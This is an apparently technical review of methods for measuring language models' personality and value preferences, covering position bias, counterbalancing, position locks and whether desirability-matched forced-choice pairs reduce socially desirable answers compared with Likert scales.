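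Matching two statements on desirability makes a model's preference between them weak only if the model chooses by desirability. A model playing someone meticulous but incurious has a good reason to choose "Pay attention to details" over "Enjoy thinking about things", even if the two are equally desirable. Position should decide more answers when a model is only trying to look good, or when it has no clear self-description to draw on.

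Experiments on other kinds of choice support the idea that position matters most when options are close. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between two investment portfolios by answering A or B. When the portfolios were identical, nine of the models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. But Buchanan and Foster had corrected this second result for position, so the worse portfolio may still have sometimes won in one of the two orders.

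*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern in 41 open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper compared questions whose answer changed with the order of the options against questions whose answer stayed the same. For a typical model and benchmark, when one question of each kind was picked at random, the one whose answer changed had the smaller gap in probability between its top two options 85% of the time.

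### Removing the push, or hiding it

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. In the table, this almost exactly restores the probabilities the model would have without a push toward one position.

Averaging the two orders works less well when the push toward the first position is strong. With a push of 3 and a gap of 2, the model chooses its preferred statement almost every time when it comes first but only 16% of the time when it comes second. The average is 58%, which looks like a slight preference, although the model would choose the statement 98% of the time if position had no effect. With an even stronger push, the average approaches 50%.

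Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by averaging on a different scale. They take the log-odds of A over B in both orders. The push has the same sign in both, while the preference changes sign when the options swap places, so

preference = (log-odds in the first order − log-odds in the second) / 2

push = (log-odds in the first order + log-odds in the second) / 2

The same arithmetic separates a trait from a tendency to favour one end of the scale in positively and negatively keyed Likert items. It assumes that the position habit is equally strong in both orders.

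Their results show that a strong position bias can coexist with orderly preferences. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, almost always chose the same letter when the portfolios were identical. After the correction, its rankings were consistent in 97% of the sets of three portfolios where consistency could be tested. The method needs fairly precise probabilities, which researchers can read directly from an open-weight model. If a closed model answers B in all 20 draws in both orders, researchers can tell that the position bias is stronger than the preference, but not how strong the preference is.

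The arithmetic also works for graded answers. Suppose a model answers 6 on Okada and colleagues' seven-point scale, favouring the right-hand statement, and answers 4, the midpoint, after the statements swap places. Half the difference is 1, a slight preference for the statement that was first on the right. The average is 5, so the model also leans one point towards whichever statement is on the right. If it answers 5 both times, the lean is still one point, but the estimated preference is zero.

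### When a locked model looks neutral

A model has a position lock on a pair of statements if it picks the same letter even when the statements are swapped. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that researchers can easily mistake a position lock for neutrality.

They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two defensible actions that represent different values, such as candour and care, or tradition and innovation. No law or safety rule favoured either action. The models had to reply with a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 with the options in each order, for 720 answers per model.

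To measure how firmly a model commits to one side, Won and colleagues use a concentration index, the average over all dilemmas of

2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of draws in which the model chose a given side. A model that always chooses the same side scores 1, and one that splits its choices evenly scores 0.

On one dilemma, Claude Fable 5 chose the same side in 93% of draws, changing its letter when the options swapped places. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws in both orders, so it chose each side half the time and scored 0, as a model with perfectly balanced values would.

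Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the most common letter is the same in both orders. These are the results for all nine models, with the last column showing the share of dilemmas that were not locked:

| Model | Concentration | Locked dilemmas (of 18) | Share not locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 | 0.50 |
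| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Grok 3 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |

Concentration and the number of locked dilemmas correlate at −0.986, mostly because of how the two are defined. A fully locked dilemma adds 0 to the concentration index and any other dilemma adds at most 1, so the index can hardly exceed the share of dilemmas that are not locked. DeepSeek slightly exceeds this limit because it answered B in 95% of draws rather than all of them. Won and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are linked in this way and do not treat the correlation as a finding.

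Separate scores for locked and unlocked dilemmas are more informative than one overall score. Opus had a concentration of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on its seven unlocked ones. Sonnet had 0.09 on its nine locked dilemmas and 0.87 on its nine unlocked ones, so its middling overall score describes neither group. These figures don't show how committed the models would be on the locked dilemmas without the position bias.

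### How many locks to expect by chance

A model with no preference and no position bias also produces apparent locks. If it answers at random 20 times in each order, A is the more common letter with probability 0.412, B with the same probability, and the two tie with probability 0.176. The chance that the same letter wins in both orders is therefore

2 × 0.412² = 0.339

or about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 locks are far above this floor, and Opus would reach 11 or more by chance only about 2% of the time. Sonnet's nine could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues don't count its lock as established.

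The floor depends on the number of draws. With one draw in each order, a model answering at random gives the same letter twice half the time, so the floor is 0.5. Going from 20 to 40 draws per order would raise the floor to 0.38, because ties become rarer.

It also assumes that the model has no preference on any dilemma. A model with strong preferences on most of them should produce far fewer than six apparent locks, so a total below the floor may still include real locks.

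Won and colleagues suggest testing the answer letters for each dilemma instead. One way is to count how often the model answers A. If position has no effect, the model should answer A in about 20 of the 40 draws, however strong its preference, because its preferred side is labeled A in half of them. A count of 27 or more, or 13 or fewer, would occur by chance at most about 4% of the time. This test detects any strong position effect, including one that doesn't completely override the preference.

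### The same model through different software

Won and colleagues repeated the test on Opus, Sonnet and DeepSeek, the three models that had seemed least committed. They had first tested Opus and Sonnet through a command-line program for Anthropic's subscribers. For the repeat, they tested both through Anthropic's developer API, first without reasoning and then with reasoning at maximum effort. DeepSeek returned no answer without reasoning, so it has no result for that condition.

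| | Original software | API, no reasoning | API, reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, share locked | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Opus, concentration | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet, share locked | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Sonnet, concentration | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek, share locked | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek, concentration | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

An auditor using the original software could have reported that Opus was nearly neutral and DeepSeek completely neutral. Under other conditions, both models favoured particular sides on many of the same dilemmas. Won and colleagues therefore claim that a low concentration cannot count as evidence of neutrality until researchers have ruled out a lock. They do not claim that the answers with reasoning are the models' true values.

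Reasoning explains less of the change than one might infer from the table, because concentration in Opus and Sonnet rose when the researchers switched to the API, with reasoning off both before and after. One possible cause is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a program adds to every request. Adding a generic system prompt to API requests changed how often the models chose a given side of a dilemma, by an average of 17 percentage points for Opus and 13 for Sonnet. But it did not reproduce Opus's answers from the original software.

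With reasoning enabled, Opus's locked dilemmas fell from seven to four. That drop could be chance, and Opus reasoned before only 18% of its answers even at maximum effort. DeepSeek improved much more, but its software changed at the same time.

The researchers also varied reasoning effort in a newer model, Claude Opus 5, using English versions of the dilemmas. The share of answers preceded by reasoning rose from 0 to 22%, while the number of locked dilemmas stayed at zero or one. Because hardly any dilemmas were locked at the lowest setting, this experiment can't show whether reasoning removes locks.

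*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that neither asking models to reason step by step nor telling them that the options are in random order eliminated position bias.

### Refusals that become answers

Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 draws (10.3%) through the API, but never through the subscription software. Its stated reasons were that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation, or that the decision was not its to make. In a separate run, adding the generic system prompt to API requests reduced its refusals from 85 to none. The other three Claude models never refused in the same API test.

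A refusal may be the most accurate response from a model with no settled preference. If the software pressures the model to answer anyway, the data will contain only the letter of the option it chose, with no sign of its reluctance.

Careless processing of the answers can have the same effect. Won and colleagues first used a program that accepted any A or B in the text as the answer. On one dilemma, 26 of Haiku's 40 answers were refusals or evasions, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The program extracted a letter from each, which produced a false lock. The researchers later accepted only answers that began with A or B, which they could do because they had saved the full text.

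### How often order changes the answer

Position sometimes matters less. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. In one task, JEV judged which of two survey answers about interest rates showed more knowledge, for 28,040 pairs. In the other, it judged which of two answers about the US debt ceiling expressed more uncertainty. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first task and 8.5% in the second. Scores calculated from each order correlated at 0.982.

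Most of the flips came from close calls, as these results from the first task show:

| Probability JEV gave its choice | Pairs | Winner changed with order |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

The low overall rate depends on the mix of pairs. The survey answers were paired at random, so many pairs had an obvious winner, and JEV gave its choice a probability above 0.85 in 58% of pairs. If a matched questionnaire had mostly close calls, the rate could be nearer to 37%. The scores agreed so well partly because each drew on about twenty comparisons, which lets individual flips average out. JEV was also judging texts written by people, which may be easier than describing itself.

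In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) found more order-driven answers when models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, paper or film. Position decided the answer on 8% to 84% of items, depending on the models and the material, with a median of 40%. Most items were answered only once in each order, so some of these order-driven answers could be chance.

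A model's overall rate of choosing the first option can hide a position habit. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, which seems close to balanced. But if a model picks the first option in 20% of pairs and the second in another 20%, whichever order the options appear in, it could still choose the first option half the time overall, even though position decided 40% of its answers.

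Ok and colleagues prove that, with two options, the distance of the first option's overall share from 50% equals the proportion of items that flip multiplied by the distance from 50% among those items. If 40% of items flip and 60% of their answers go to the first option, its overall share is only 54%.

### Noise, indifference or inattention

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of models' preferences between outcomes, argues that models pick A in both orders to express indifference when the format doesn't let them say so. As evidence, it reports that a statistical model that assumes stable preferences fits the choices much better when researchers average over both orders, which counts picking A both times as a 50–50 preference. It also finds that order effects are rarer in larger models.

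The better fit is weak evidence for this interpretation. Averaging cancels any push unrelated to content, so it should improve the fit whether the model is expressing indifference or ignoring the options. The link between flips and close options is stronger evidence, but a lock shows only that the push is stronger than the preference. DeepSeek locked on all 18 dilemmas through one program and on only four through another, so its answers through the first program cannot have reflected stable indifference.

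Repeated draws help separate noise from a lock. Suppose a model sees a pair 20 times in each order:

| Times it chose the statement when shown first | When shown second | Average | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 93% | Clear preference |
| 11 | 9 | 50% | No clear preference, answers vary at random |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | Position lock |
| 20 | 10 | 75% | Preference and position push of similar strength |

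Repeating a question in only one order would not reveal a position habit, because 20 identical answers look like a firm preference. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison at equal cost in which GPT-4 agreed with human judgements 60.9% of the time with six repeated samples, and 62.5% when researchers spread the samples over different orders. The difference is small, but it suggests that a researcher with a limited budget should add the second order before adding more repeats.

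Researchers can add pairs with an obvious answer to test whether a model is nearly indifferent between two statements or is not responding to their content. A model that tends to choose desirable statements should pick "Pay attention to details" over "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" in either order. If it gives the same letter in both orders, it is probably not responding to the content. If it picks the desirable statement in both orders and repeats the same letter only on matched pairs, it is more plausibly near-indifferent between the matched statements.

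A tie option lets the model express indifference directly. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of dilemmas about AI risk, reports how often they occur, and excludes them when ranking a model's values. Without such options, undecided models may not split their answers evenly between the remaining choices. When *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the "uncertain" option from a yes-no question, almost all of the answers that had been "uncertain" became "yes".

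Tie options also have weaknesses. JEV could declare two survey answers equal, but only about 2% of pairs dropped out of the analysis as ties. In a fifth of the remaining pairs, it gave its choice a probability below 0.50. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that 7.8% of questions on a social-bias test switched between an answer and "unknown" when only the order of the options changed, although the overall rate of "unknown" answers hardly changed. Researchers who add a tie option should rotate it through every position.

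On Okada and colleagues' graded scale, the midpoint of 4 acts as a tie option. It stays at 4 when the statements are swapped, so swapping can't distinguish a model that answers 4 out of habit from one that finds both statements equally accurate. Pairs with an obvious answer would also help tell these two cases apart.

### What a lock does to trait scores

If a model picks whichever statement comes first and researchers use only one order, traits whose statements come first more often score higher. If researchers use both orders, each pair answered this way gives half a point to each trait, which flattens the profile.

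A position lock can look like resistance to faking. Suppose a model has a position lock on 60% of the pairs under both honest and fake-good instructions. After averaging, only the other 40% can register a change, so the measured shift would be less than half what it would be if the model's answers changed equally on every pair. If the model's assigned traits drove its honest answers, the lock could also appear only under the fake-good instruction. Its scores would then move towards the middle of the profile, which could look like modesty.

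### A procedure for checking the answers

Won and colleagues propose reporting the share of locked items beside every concentration score. Their steps can be adapted to a matched questionnaire:

1. Present every pair in both orders, in separate sessions. Swapping two statements while A stays at the top changes both the letter and the position of each statement, so the swap alone can't show which of them matters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) labels the options of each comparison with two random letters, which prevents a general preference for A from favouring either option. Any remaining order effect then comes mainly from position.
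2. Draw repeated answers in each order, and add a few pairs with an obvious answer. With 20 draws per order, a questionnaire of 30 pairs takes 1,200 answers. For a study with 50 personas, one draw per persona in each order gives 100 answers per pair. This is enough to detect a strong push in that pair but not to show which personas caused it.
3. Save the full text of every answer. Count refusals, ties and unreadable answers separately, and report them for each pair, because they may be concentrated in a few.
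4. For each pair, check whether the most common letter is the same in both orders. Compare the share of locked pairs with the chance floor for that number of draws, and test each pair's letter counts as well.
5. Repeat the check under every instruction and through every program used in the study. Record the model version, the system prompt and the reasoning setting.
6. Calculate the results with and without the locked pairs. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, leaving out the items decided by position changed a model's preference for machine-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by as much as 42. But it did not change the main conclusion, that the models showed no detectable preference for their own writing.

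Locked pairs are probably the ones where the model had the weakest preference, so leaving them out can make the model look more decided than it is. They may also be unevenly spread across traits. If most of them contain a conscientiousness statement, the reduced questionnaire will measure conscientiousness poorly. Researchers should therefore report how many pairs remain for each trait.

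## Testing whether the format reduces skew in language models

Two experiments tested language models on the same personality statements in Likert and forced-choice formats. One measured how consistent models' answers about themselves were. The other measured how far scores moved when models playing people with known traits were asked to make a good impression. Only the second measured skew. It found much less skew with forced choice, but the two formats differed in several ways, so the cause is still uncertain.

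### Asking models about their nature as an AI

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave six models a Big Five questionnaire of 120 statements, 24 for each trait. To build the forced-choice version, they had the same models rate each statement's desirability from 1 to 10 and took the median. They then sorted the statements by hand into blocks of three, each measuring a different trait. Median ratings within a block could differ by up to two points, or 22% of the scale.

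The researchers arranged the 120 statements into five such questionnaires, so that each statement appeared alongside different ones. They gave each model one block at a time to rank, in all six possible orders, for a total of 1,200 rankings per model. In the Likert version, each model rated every statement ten times on a seven-point scale, also for a total of 1,200 answers.

Li and colleagues scored each trait by adding up points from the rankings. A positively keyed statement counted as 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third. They reversed these values for negatively keyed statements.

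The prompt asked models to rank the statements by "how similar they are to your nature as an AI", with first place labelled "Very similar to me" and third place "Not similar to me at all". A model given three unflattering statements therefore had to describe one of them as very similar to itself. Statements such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training, and the researchers repeated the prompt until they got a valid ranking. They acknowledge that this may have made the answers less authentic.

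They then calculated a consistency index for each format, with 1 as the highest possible value:

| Model | Forced choice | Likert items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.824 | 0.333 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 |

Five of the six models have a higher index for forced choice, but the columns are not comparable because each index measures a different kind of consistency.

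### Two indices that measure different things

The forced-choice index measures how consistently a model ranks the same statements when their order of presentation changes. For each pair of statements in a block, it counts how often each one ranks above the other across the six presentations, then divides the larger count by six. If a model ranks A above B five times and B above A once, the pair scores 5/6. The index is the average score over all pairs.

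The lowest possible value is therefore 0.5, not 0. A model that always ranks the statements in the order shown scores exactly 0.5, because A comes before B in three of the six orders. A model that ranks at random scores higher than that, because six random results rarely split evenly. The larger count is 3 with probability 20/64, 4 with probability 30/64, 5 with probability 12/64 and 6 with probability 2/64. Its average is 3.94, so the index comes to

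3.94 / 6 ≈ 0.66

Against this baseline, GLM's 0.784 is not very high, while the values above 0.9 show that the rankings mostly hold whatever the order. The index also gives an upper bound on the number of position locks. A comparison that depends entirely on position scores 0.5, and no comparison scores more than 1, so position can fully decide at most 14% of DeepSeek's comparisons and 43% of GLM's.

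The Likert index compares positively and negatively keyed statements instead. For each trait, Li and colleagues averaged the ratings of the positively keyed statements and the flipped ratings of the negatively keyed ones, then calculated

1 − |difference between the two averages| / 7

and averaged the result over the five traits.

In the formula by Meyer and colleagues, the positively keyed ratings average θ + b and the flipped negatively keyed ones average θ − b, where θ is the trait and b is the lean towards one end of the scale. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the trait and leaves 2b. Llama's index of 0.333 corresponds to an average lean of 2.3 points, out of a maximum of 3 on a seven-point scale. Claude's corresponds to 1.2 points and GLM's to 0.5.

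Random answers score well on this index. A respondent who picks numbers at random averages about 4 on both kinds of statement, which gives a value close to 1. A respondent who always answers 4 scores exactly 1, and one who always answers 7 scores 0.14. Five of the 56 models tested by Meyer and colleagues did give the same number for every statement in the questionnaire.

| Way of answering | Forced-choice index | Likert index |
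|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.66 | About 1 |
| By position, or always the highest number | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Always the most flattering answer | 1 | 1 |

The last row matters most for skew. A model that always flatters itself rates desirable statements 7 and undesirable ones 1, so its two averages agree perfectly after flipping. If it always ranks the statements from most to least flattering, the order in which they appear doesn't affect its ranking. Neither index can detect socially desirable responding, so the table doesn't show whether forced choice reduced it.

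Li and colleagues suggest that the low Likert values may reflect bias in how models respond to differently keyed statements, which is the better explanation. The bias has little to do with social desirability, because it shifts all of a model's ratings in the same direction, whereas socially desirable responding would raise some and lower others.

Part of the lean may come from statements that don't apply to an AI. Okada and colleagues' inventory includes the extraversion statements "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Avoid contacts with others". A model could deny both because it has no social life. Each denial is reasonable, but together they look like a tendency to disagree.

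Positively and negatively keyed statements also differ in content. In the 120-statement questionnaire, extraversion has 18 positively keyed statements and six negatively keyed ones. Within agreeableness, all the statements about modesty, cooperation and morality are negatively keyed. A model that is more trusting than modest could therefore get different averages on the two kinds of statement without any lean.

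### Why extraversion looks so low

Both formats gave the models high scores on conscientiousness and agreeableness, middling scores on openness and low scores on neuroticism and extraversion. Forced choice put conscientiousness clearly above agreeableness in most models, while the Likert scores for the two were nearly the same. Forced choice also gave much lower extraversion scores than the Likert items did.

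Li and colleagues think the lower extraversion score is more accurate. They argue that models have no real need for parties or friendships but may rate themselves as sociable because the people in their training text do. A simpler explanation for the lower score is the way the questionnaire is scored.

If the statements in a block are all positively keyed, or all negatively keyed, the three scores are 1, 0 and −1 in some order and add up to zero. A block that mixes keyings can have a different total. But the researchers' ratings show that positively keyed statements tend to be desirable for every trait except neuroticism, where the reverse holds. Blocks matched on desirability should therefore mostly have the same keying once neuroticism is reversed into emotional stability, so

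openness + conscientiousness + extraversion + agreeableness + emotional stability ≈ 0

Suppose a model scores 6 on conscientiousness, 3 on agreeableness and 4 on emotional stability. Openness and extraversion must then add up to about −13, however curious or sociable the model is. If openness is −4, extraversion must be about −9.

Counting can also turn a small difference into a large one. A model might accurately rate itself 6 out of 7 on four desirable traits and 5 on extraversion, and rank statements accordingly. It would then always put the extraversion statement last in a block of desirable statements and the negatively keyed extraversion statement first in a block of undesirable ones. Each of these rankings subtracts a point, so its extraversion score would be −24, the lowest possible, even though 5 out of 7 is above the middle of the scale.

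The low rank may still be real. Extraversion was also among the lowest Likert scores, and it would be surprising if a chatbot were more sociable than diligent. But calling the score "much lower" compares a score relative to other traits with one on an absolute scale, so it is not evidence that forced choice removed any flattery. The number of blocks that combine a desirable end of one trait with an undesirable end of another would show how close to constant the total is.

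The paper concludes that temperature affects forced choice less than Likert items, but the researchers varied temperature only for the forced-choice version, so they had no equivalent Likert results for comparison. Across 11 temperature steps from 0 to 1, the forced-choice index changed little overall, although it fell for Llama and GLM above 0.7.

The paper also concludes that forced choice captures differences between models better, but its example is GPT-3.5-turbo, whose Likert scores differed markedly from the other models' and whose forced-choice scores resembled theirs. This is an improvement if the other models' self-reports are accurate and GPT-3.5-turbo's Likert ratings are distorted, but if GPT-3.5-turbo really is different, forced choice removed a real difference from the scores. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody knows the true profile of any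 of these models.

### Playing fifty people, honestly and to impress

Okada and colleagues solved that problem by assigning the profiles. They drew trait levels for 50 imaginary people from a distribution with the correlations found in humans, then turned each person's levels into five sentences, one per trait. The sentences listed adjectives with words such as "extremely", "very" or "a bit" to show how strongly each trait applied. They prompted the model to answer all the questions as that person would.

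Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played all 50 personas. In the honest condition, the prompt asked them to present themselves as they really are. In the fake-good condition, it asked them to make a really good impression and present themselves in the best possible light. Under each instruction, the models rated 60 statements one at a time and also compared the same statements in the 30 desirability-matched pairs, giving 81,000 answers in total.

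The researchers converted the answers into trait scores with IRT and calculated how much each persona's score changed. For persona i and a given trait,

Δᵢ = fake-good score − honest score

The effect size, dz, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

dz = mean(Δ) / SD(Δ)

They reversed its sign for neuroticism, so a positive value always means a shift in the desirable direction. Following common guidelines, they treated values up to 0.2 as negligible, those from 0.2 to 0.5 as a reason for caution, and those above 0.5 as a reason to avoid the questionnaire.

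On Likert items, every model shifted in the desirable direction on every trait, and the shifts were consistently large. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. Every model's average shift across the five traits was smaller with matched pairs than with Likert items. Most of these averages were above 0.5 on Likert items, and most were below 0.5 on matched pairs.

Some models still shifted noticeably on the matched pairs, and model size did not reliably predict which ones. The models with the largest Likert shifts improved most, but this was likely anyway because they had the most room to improve.

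With only 50 personas, the shift for a single model and trait is uncertain. An estimate of 0.2 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so a shift that looks negligible may not be. A fall in the average for all nine models is much harder to attribute to chance.

### What the effect size leaves out

Most studies of faking in people divide the shift by the standard deviation of the scores, but dz divides it by the standard deviation of the changes. If scores vary equally under both instructions and correlate at r, the two measures are related by

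dz = d / √(2(1 − r))

where d is the more familiar measure. At r = 0.5 they are equal. At r = 0.9, dz is more than twice as large as d, because nearly everyone changes by the same amount. Okada and colleagues describe the Likert shifts as comparable to those of people told to fake, but caution that the human studies used varied questionnaires and scoring. The comparison also requires the same denominator.

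Using dz makes sense here because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each format, so one unit of agreeableness may not mean the same in both. The dz statistic divides a change by the spread of changes in the same format, which cancels the unit.

However, random error makes dz smaller, so a noisier format can appear to reduce faking even when it doesn't. Suppose faking raises a trait by an average of 0.5 in both formats, and the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. If each Likert score has a typical error of 0.3, the measured changes have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 2 × 0.3²) = 0.52, and dz is 0.96. If each forced-choice score has a typical error of 0.55, the standard deviation rises to 0.83, and dz falls to 0.60.

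Noise of this size could not shrink a very large shift to near zero, but it could account for some of the reduction. The average change in ordinary score units would help show how much.

### Why recovery belongs beside the shift

A format can produce no shift because its answers contain no information, so Okada and colleagues also report recovery, the correlation across the 50 personas between the assigned trait levels and the estimated scores. They call a correlation of 0.70 or more strong, 0.50 to 0.70 acceptable, and anything lower insufficient.

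Likert items often recovered the personas better, but most of the correlations for matched pairs were at least 0.50, which rules out the possibility that the models answered the pairs at random or chose the midpoint throughout. However, 0.50 is not a demanding standard, because at that correlation the scores explain 25% of the variation in the assigned traits. At 0.70 they explain 49%.

These recovery figures, which the researchers plot against the shifts, come from the honest condition only. That leaves out an important case, as a comparison of five ways of answering shows:

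| How the model answers | Average shift | Recovery, honest | Recovery, fake-good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the persona under both instructions | None | High | High |
| Follows the persona, then inflates its desirable traits when told to impress | Large | High | Reduced if personas become more alike |
| Follows the persona, then answers at random when told to impress | Near zero | High | None |
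| Flatters every persona by the same amount under both instructions | None | High | High |
| Answers 4 to every pair | None | None | None |

The first and third rows have the same shift and the same honest recovery. In the first row, the format made the model keep to its persona, while in the third it replaced a flattering answer with noise. Only recovery in the fake-good condition distinguishes them. Okada and colleagues also define this measure, and other researchers could calculate it from the published data.

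The third row is more plausible because the scale has a midpoint, 4, labeled "About the same". A model instructed to make a good impression could reasonably choose it when two statements are equally attractive. If this happened often, the profiles would flatten in the fake-good condition and the average shift would stay small. Comparing the share of 4s under each instruction would show whether this was happening.

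The case in the fourth row is harder to detect. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, so recovery would stay the same if a model made every persona one standard deviation more agreeable. The shift wouldn't show it either, because the same flattery is present in both conditions.

### What else changed between the formats

Both formats used the same 60 statements, which gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Okada and colleagues note that this may put matched pairs at a disadvantage in recovery. By the standard formula for shortening a test, halving the number of ratings would lower a recovery of 0.85 to about 0.75, even with no change of format. Some or all of the pairs' lower recovery may therefore come from asking fewer questions. Asking fewer questions also makes scores noisier, which reduces dz and makes the pairs look better on skew.

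Position is another source of noise. The researchers randomised which statement appeared on the left, but they do not report showing any persona the same pair in both orders. A preference for one side should largely average out across pairs and personas, but nobody can tell from single answers which pairs have a position lock. Li and colleagues' older experiment was better designed on this point because it used every order.

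Instructed faking also differs from the skew that prompted this work. Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more desirable answers when they saw more questions at once, without being asked to make a good impression. Okada and colleagues measured how much further scores move when the prompt does ask for a good impression. If a model inflates a trait by 0.8 in the honest condition and by 1.0 in the fake-good condition, the measured shift is 0.2, so the models that inflate their scores most without being asked could look the most honest.

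In a study of people, Huber and colleagues compared explicit fake-good instructions with a subtle incentive to fake. Researchers could apply similarly mild pressure to a language model by mentioning in the prompt that a company will use the results to choose an assistant, without instructing the model how to answer.

The persona adds a further complication because, in the fake-good condition, a model has to work out how a particular person would answer when trying to impress. Its answers may reflect what it has learned about how people behave in job interviews rather than a tendency to flatter itself. Good results with personas also may not carry over to a model answering as itself. Li and colleagues asked models about themselves, but they had no measure of skew and no known profile to check the answers against.

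The most important omission from both experiments on language models is a set of pairs that are not matched on desirability. Moving from Likert items to matched pairs makes the model compare statements and also makes those statements equally desirable. If comparing is enough to reduce the shift, the rating and optimisation work is unnecessary. If the reduction depends on matching, a forced-choice questionnaire without it could be as easy to fake as a rating scale. Huber and colleagues' experiment with people did include more and less fakable versions of the same forced-choice questionnaire.

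Having models choose between options may not be enough by itself. Meyer and colleagues also gave their 56 models choice tasks about risk, and some models kept choosing the option with the same label whatever it offered. The models' average lean was 0.51 across the risk questionnaires and tasks, compared with 0.30 on the personality questionnaire. This is a different problem from flattery, but it shows that replacing ratings with choices does not remove response habits.

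Newer models have replaced all those tested in both experiments. Li and colleagues used models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, and Okada and colleagues collected their answers in December 2025. Newer models may give more accurate answers, or may be better at spotting small differences in desirability. Meyer and colleagues tested later models, such as GPT-5.4, and found less skew in proprietary models than in open ones. The skew in proprietary models was about the same as in people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion. The study did not test matched pairs, so it can't show whether they also reduce skew in later models.

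### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A new experiment could keep the personas and the Likert version and add two more sets of pairs. Comparing matched pairs with any badly matched ones would not be enough, because badly matched pairs often have opposite keyings, so they are better at detecting a rise in every trait. If their scores shifted more, the cause could be either a more obvious flattering answer or this greater sensitivity to the profile's overall level.

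The inventory by Okada and colleagues contains statements that could separate the two:

| Type of pair | Example | Desirability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, same keying | "Pay attention to details" and "Enjoy thinking about things" | 0.07 |
| Mismatched, same keying | "Respect others" and "Am the life of the party" | 2.53 |
| Mismatched, opposite keying | "Believe that others have good intentions" and "Don't talk a lot" | 2.45 |

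The first two types of pair differ mainly in how well the statements match, and the last two differ mainly in keying. The inventory has only four near-neutral statements like "Don't talk a lot", so researchers would have to write more for the third type. They should also reverse neuroticism before sorting the pairs, and choose statements with similar loadings for all three types.

A second set of personas, with the same profile shapes as the first but one standard deviation higher on every desirable trait and one lower on neuroticism, would measure sensitivity directly. Suppose the Likert scores rise by 0.9 for the new personas and the matched-pair scores by 0.1. If the fake-good instruction also raises the scores by 0.9 and 0.1, the models faked equally in both formats, and the matched-pair scores barely reflected it. This calculation needs the average changes in score units, because dz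 also depends on noise, which can differ between the formats.

Researchers could measure spontaneous skew by having a model rate each persona as an outside observer and then answer as that persona under the honest instruction. An observer has less reason to flatter, so if the self-ratings were consistently more desirable than the observer ratings, that would suggest the model presents itself too favourably even when not asked to. Both sets of answers would need to be scored with the same IRT model, using the same loadings and thresholds, to put them on the same scale. A third instruction that only hints at an incentive would show whether the results for explicit faking carry over to more ordinary situations.

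The possible explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation for the smaller shift | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model keeps to its persona when no answer is more flattering | Recovery stays high in the fake-good condition |
| The model falls back on position, chance or the midpoint | Recovery drops in the fake-good condition, with more position locks, random answers or 4s |
| Matched pairs don't register a rise in every trait | Scores hardly change for the raised personas either |
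| Comparing reduces the shift, with or without matching | Mismatched pairs with the same keying shift as little as matched ones |
| Fewer answers make dz smaller | The gap between the formats narrows when both collect the same number of answers |

More than one explanation may be right, so estimating how much each contributes is worthwhile. For each of 50 personas under each of three instructions, the main experiment would collect 180 choices (three sets of 30 pairs, in both orders) and 60 ratings, for a total of 36,000 answers per model. The raised personas would add 12,000 under the honest instruction alone. Okada and colleagues collected 9,000 per model.

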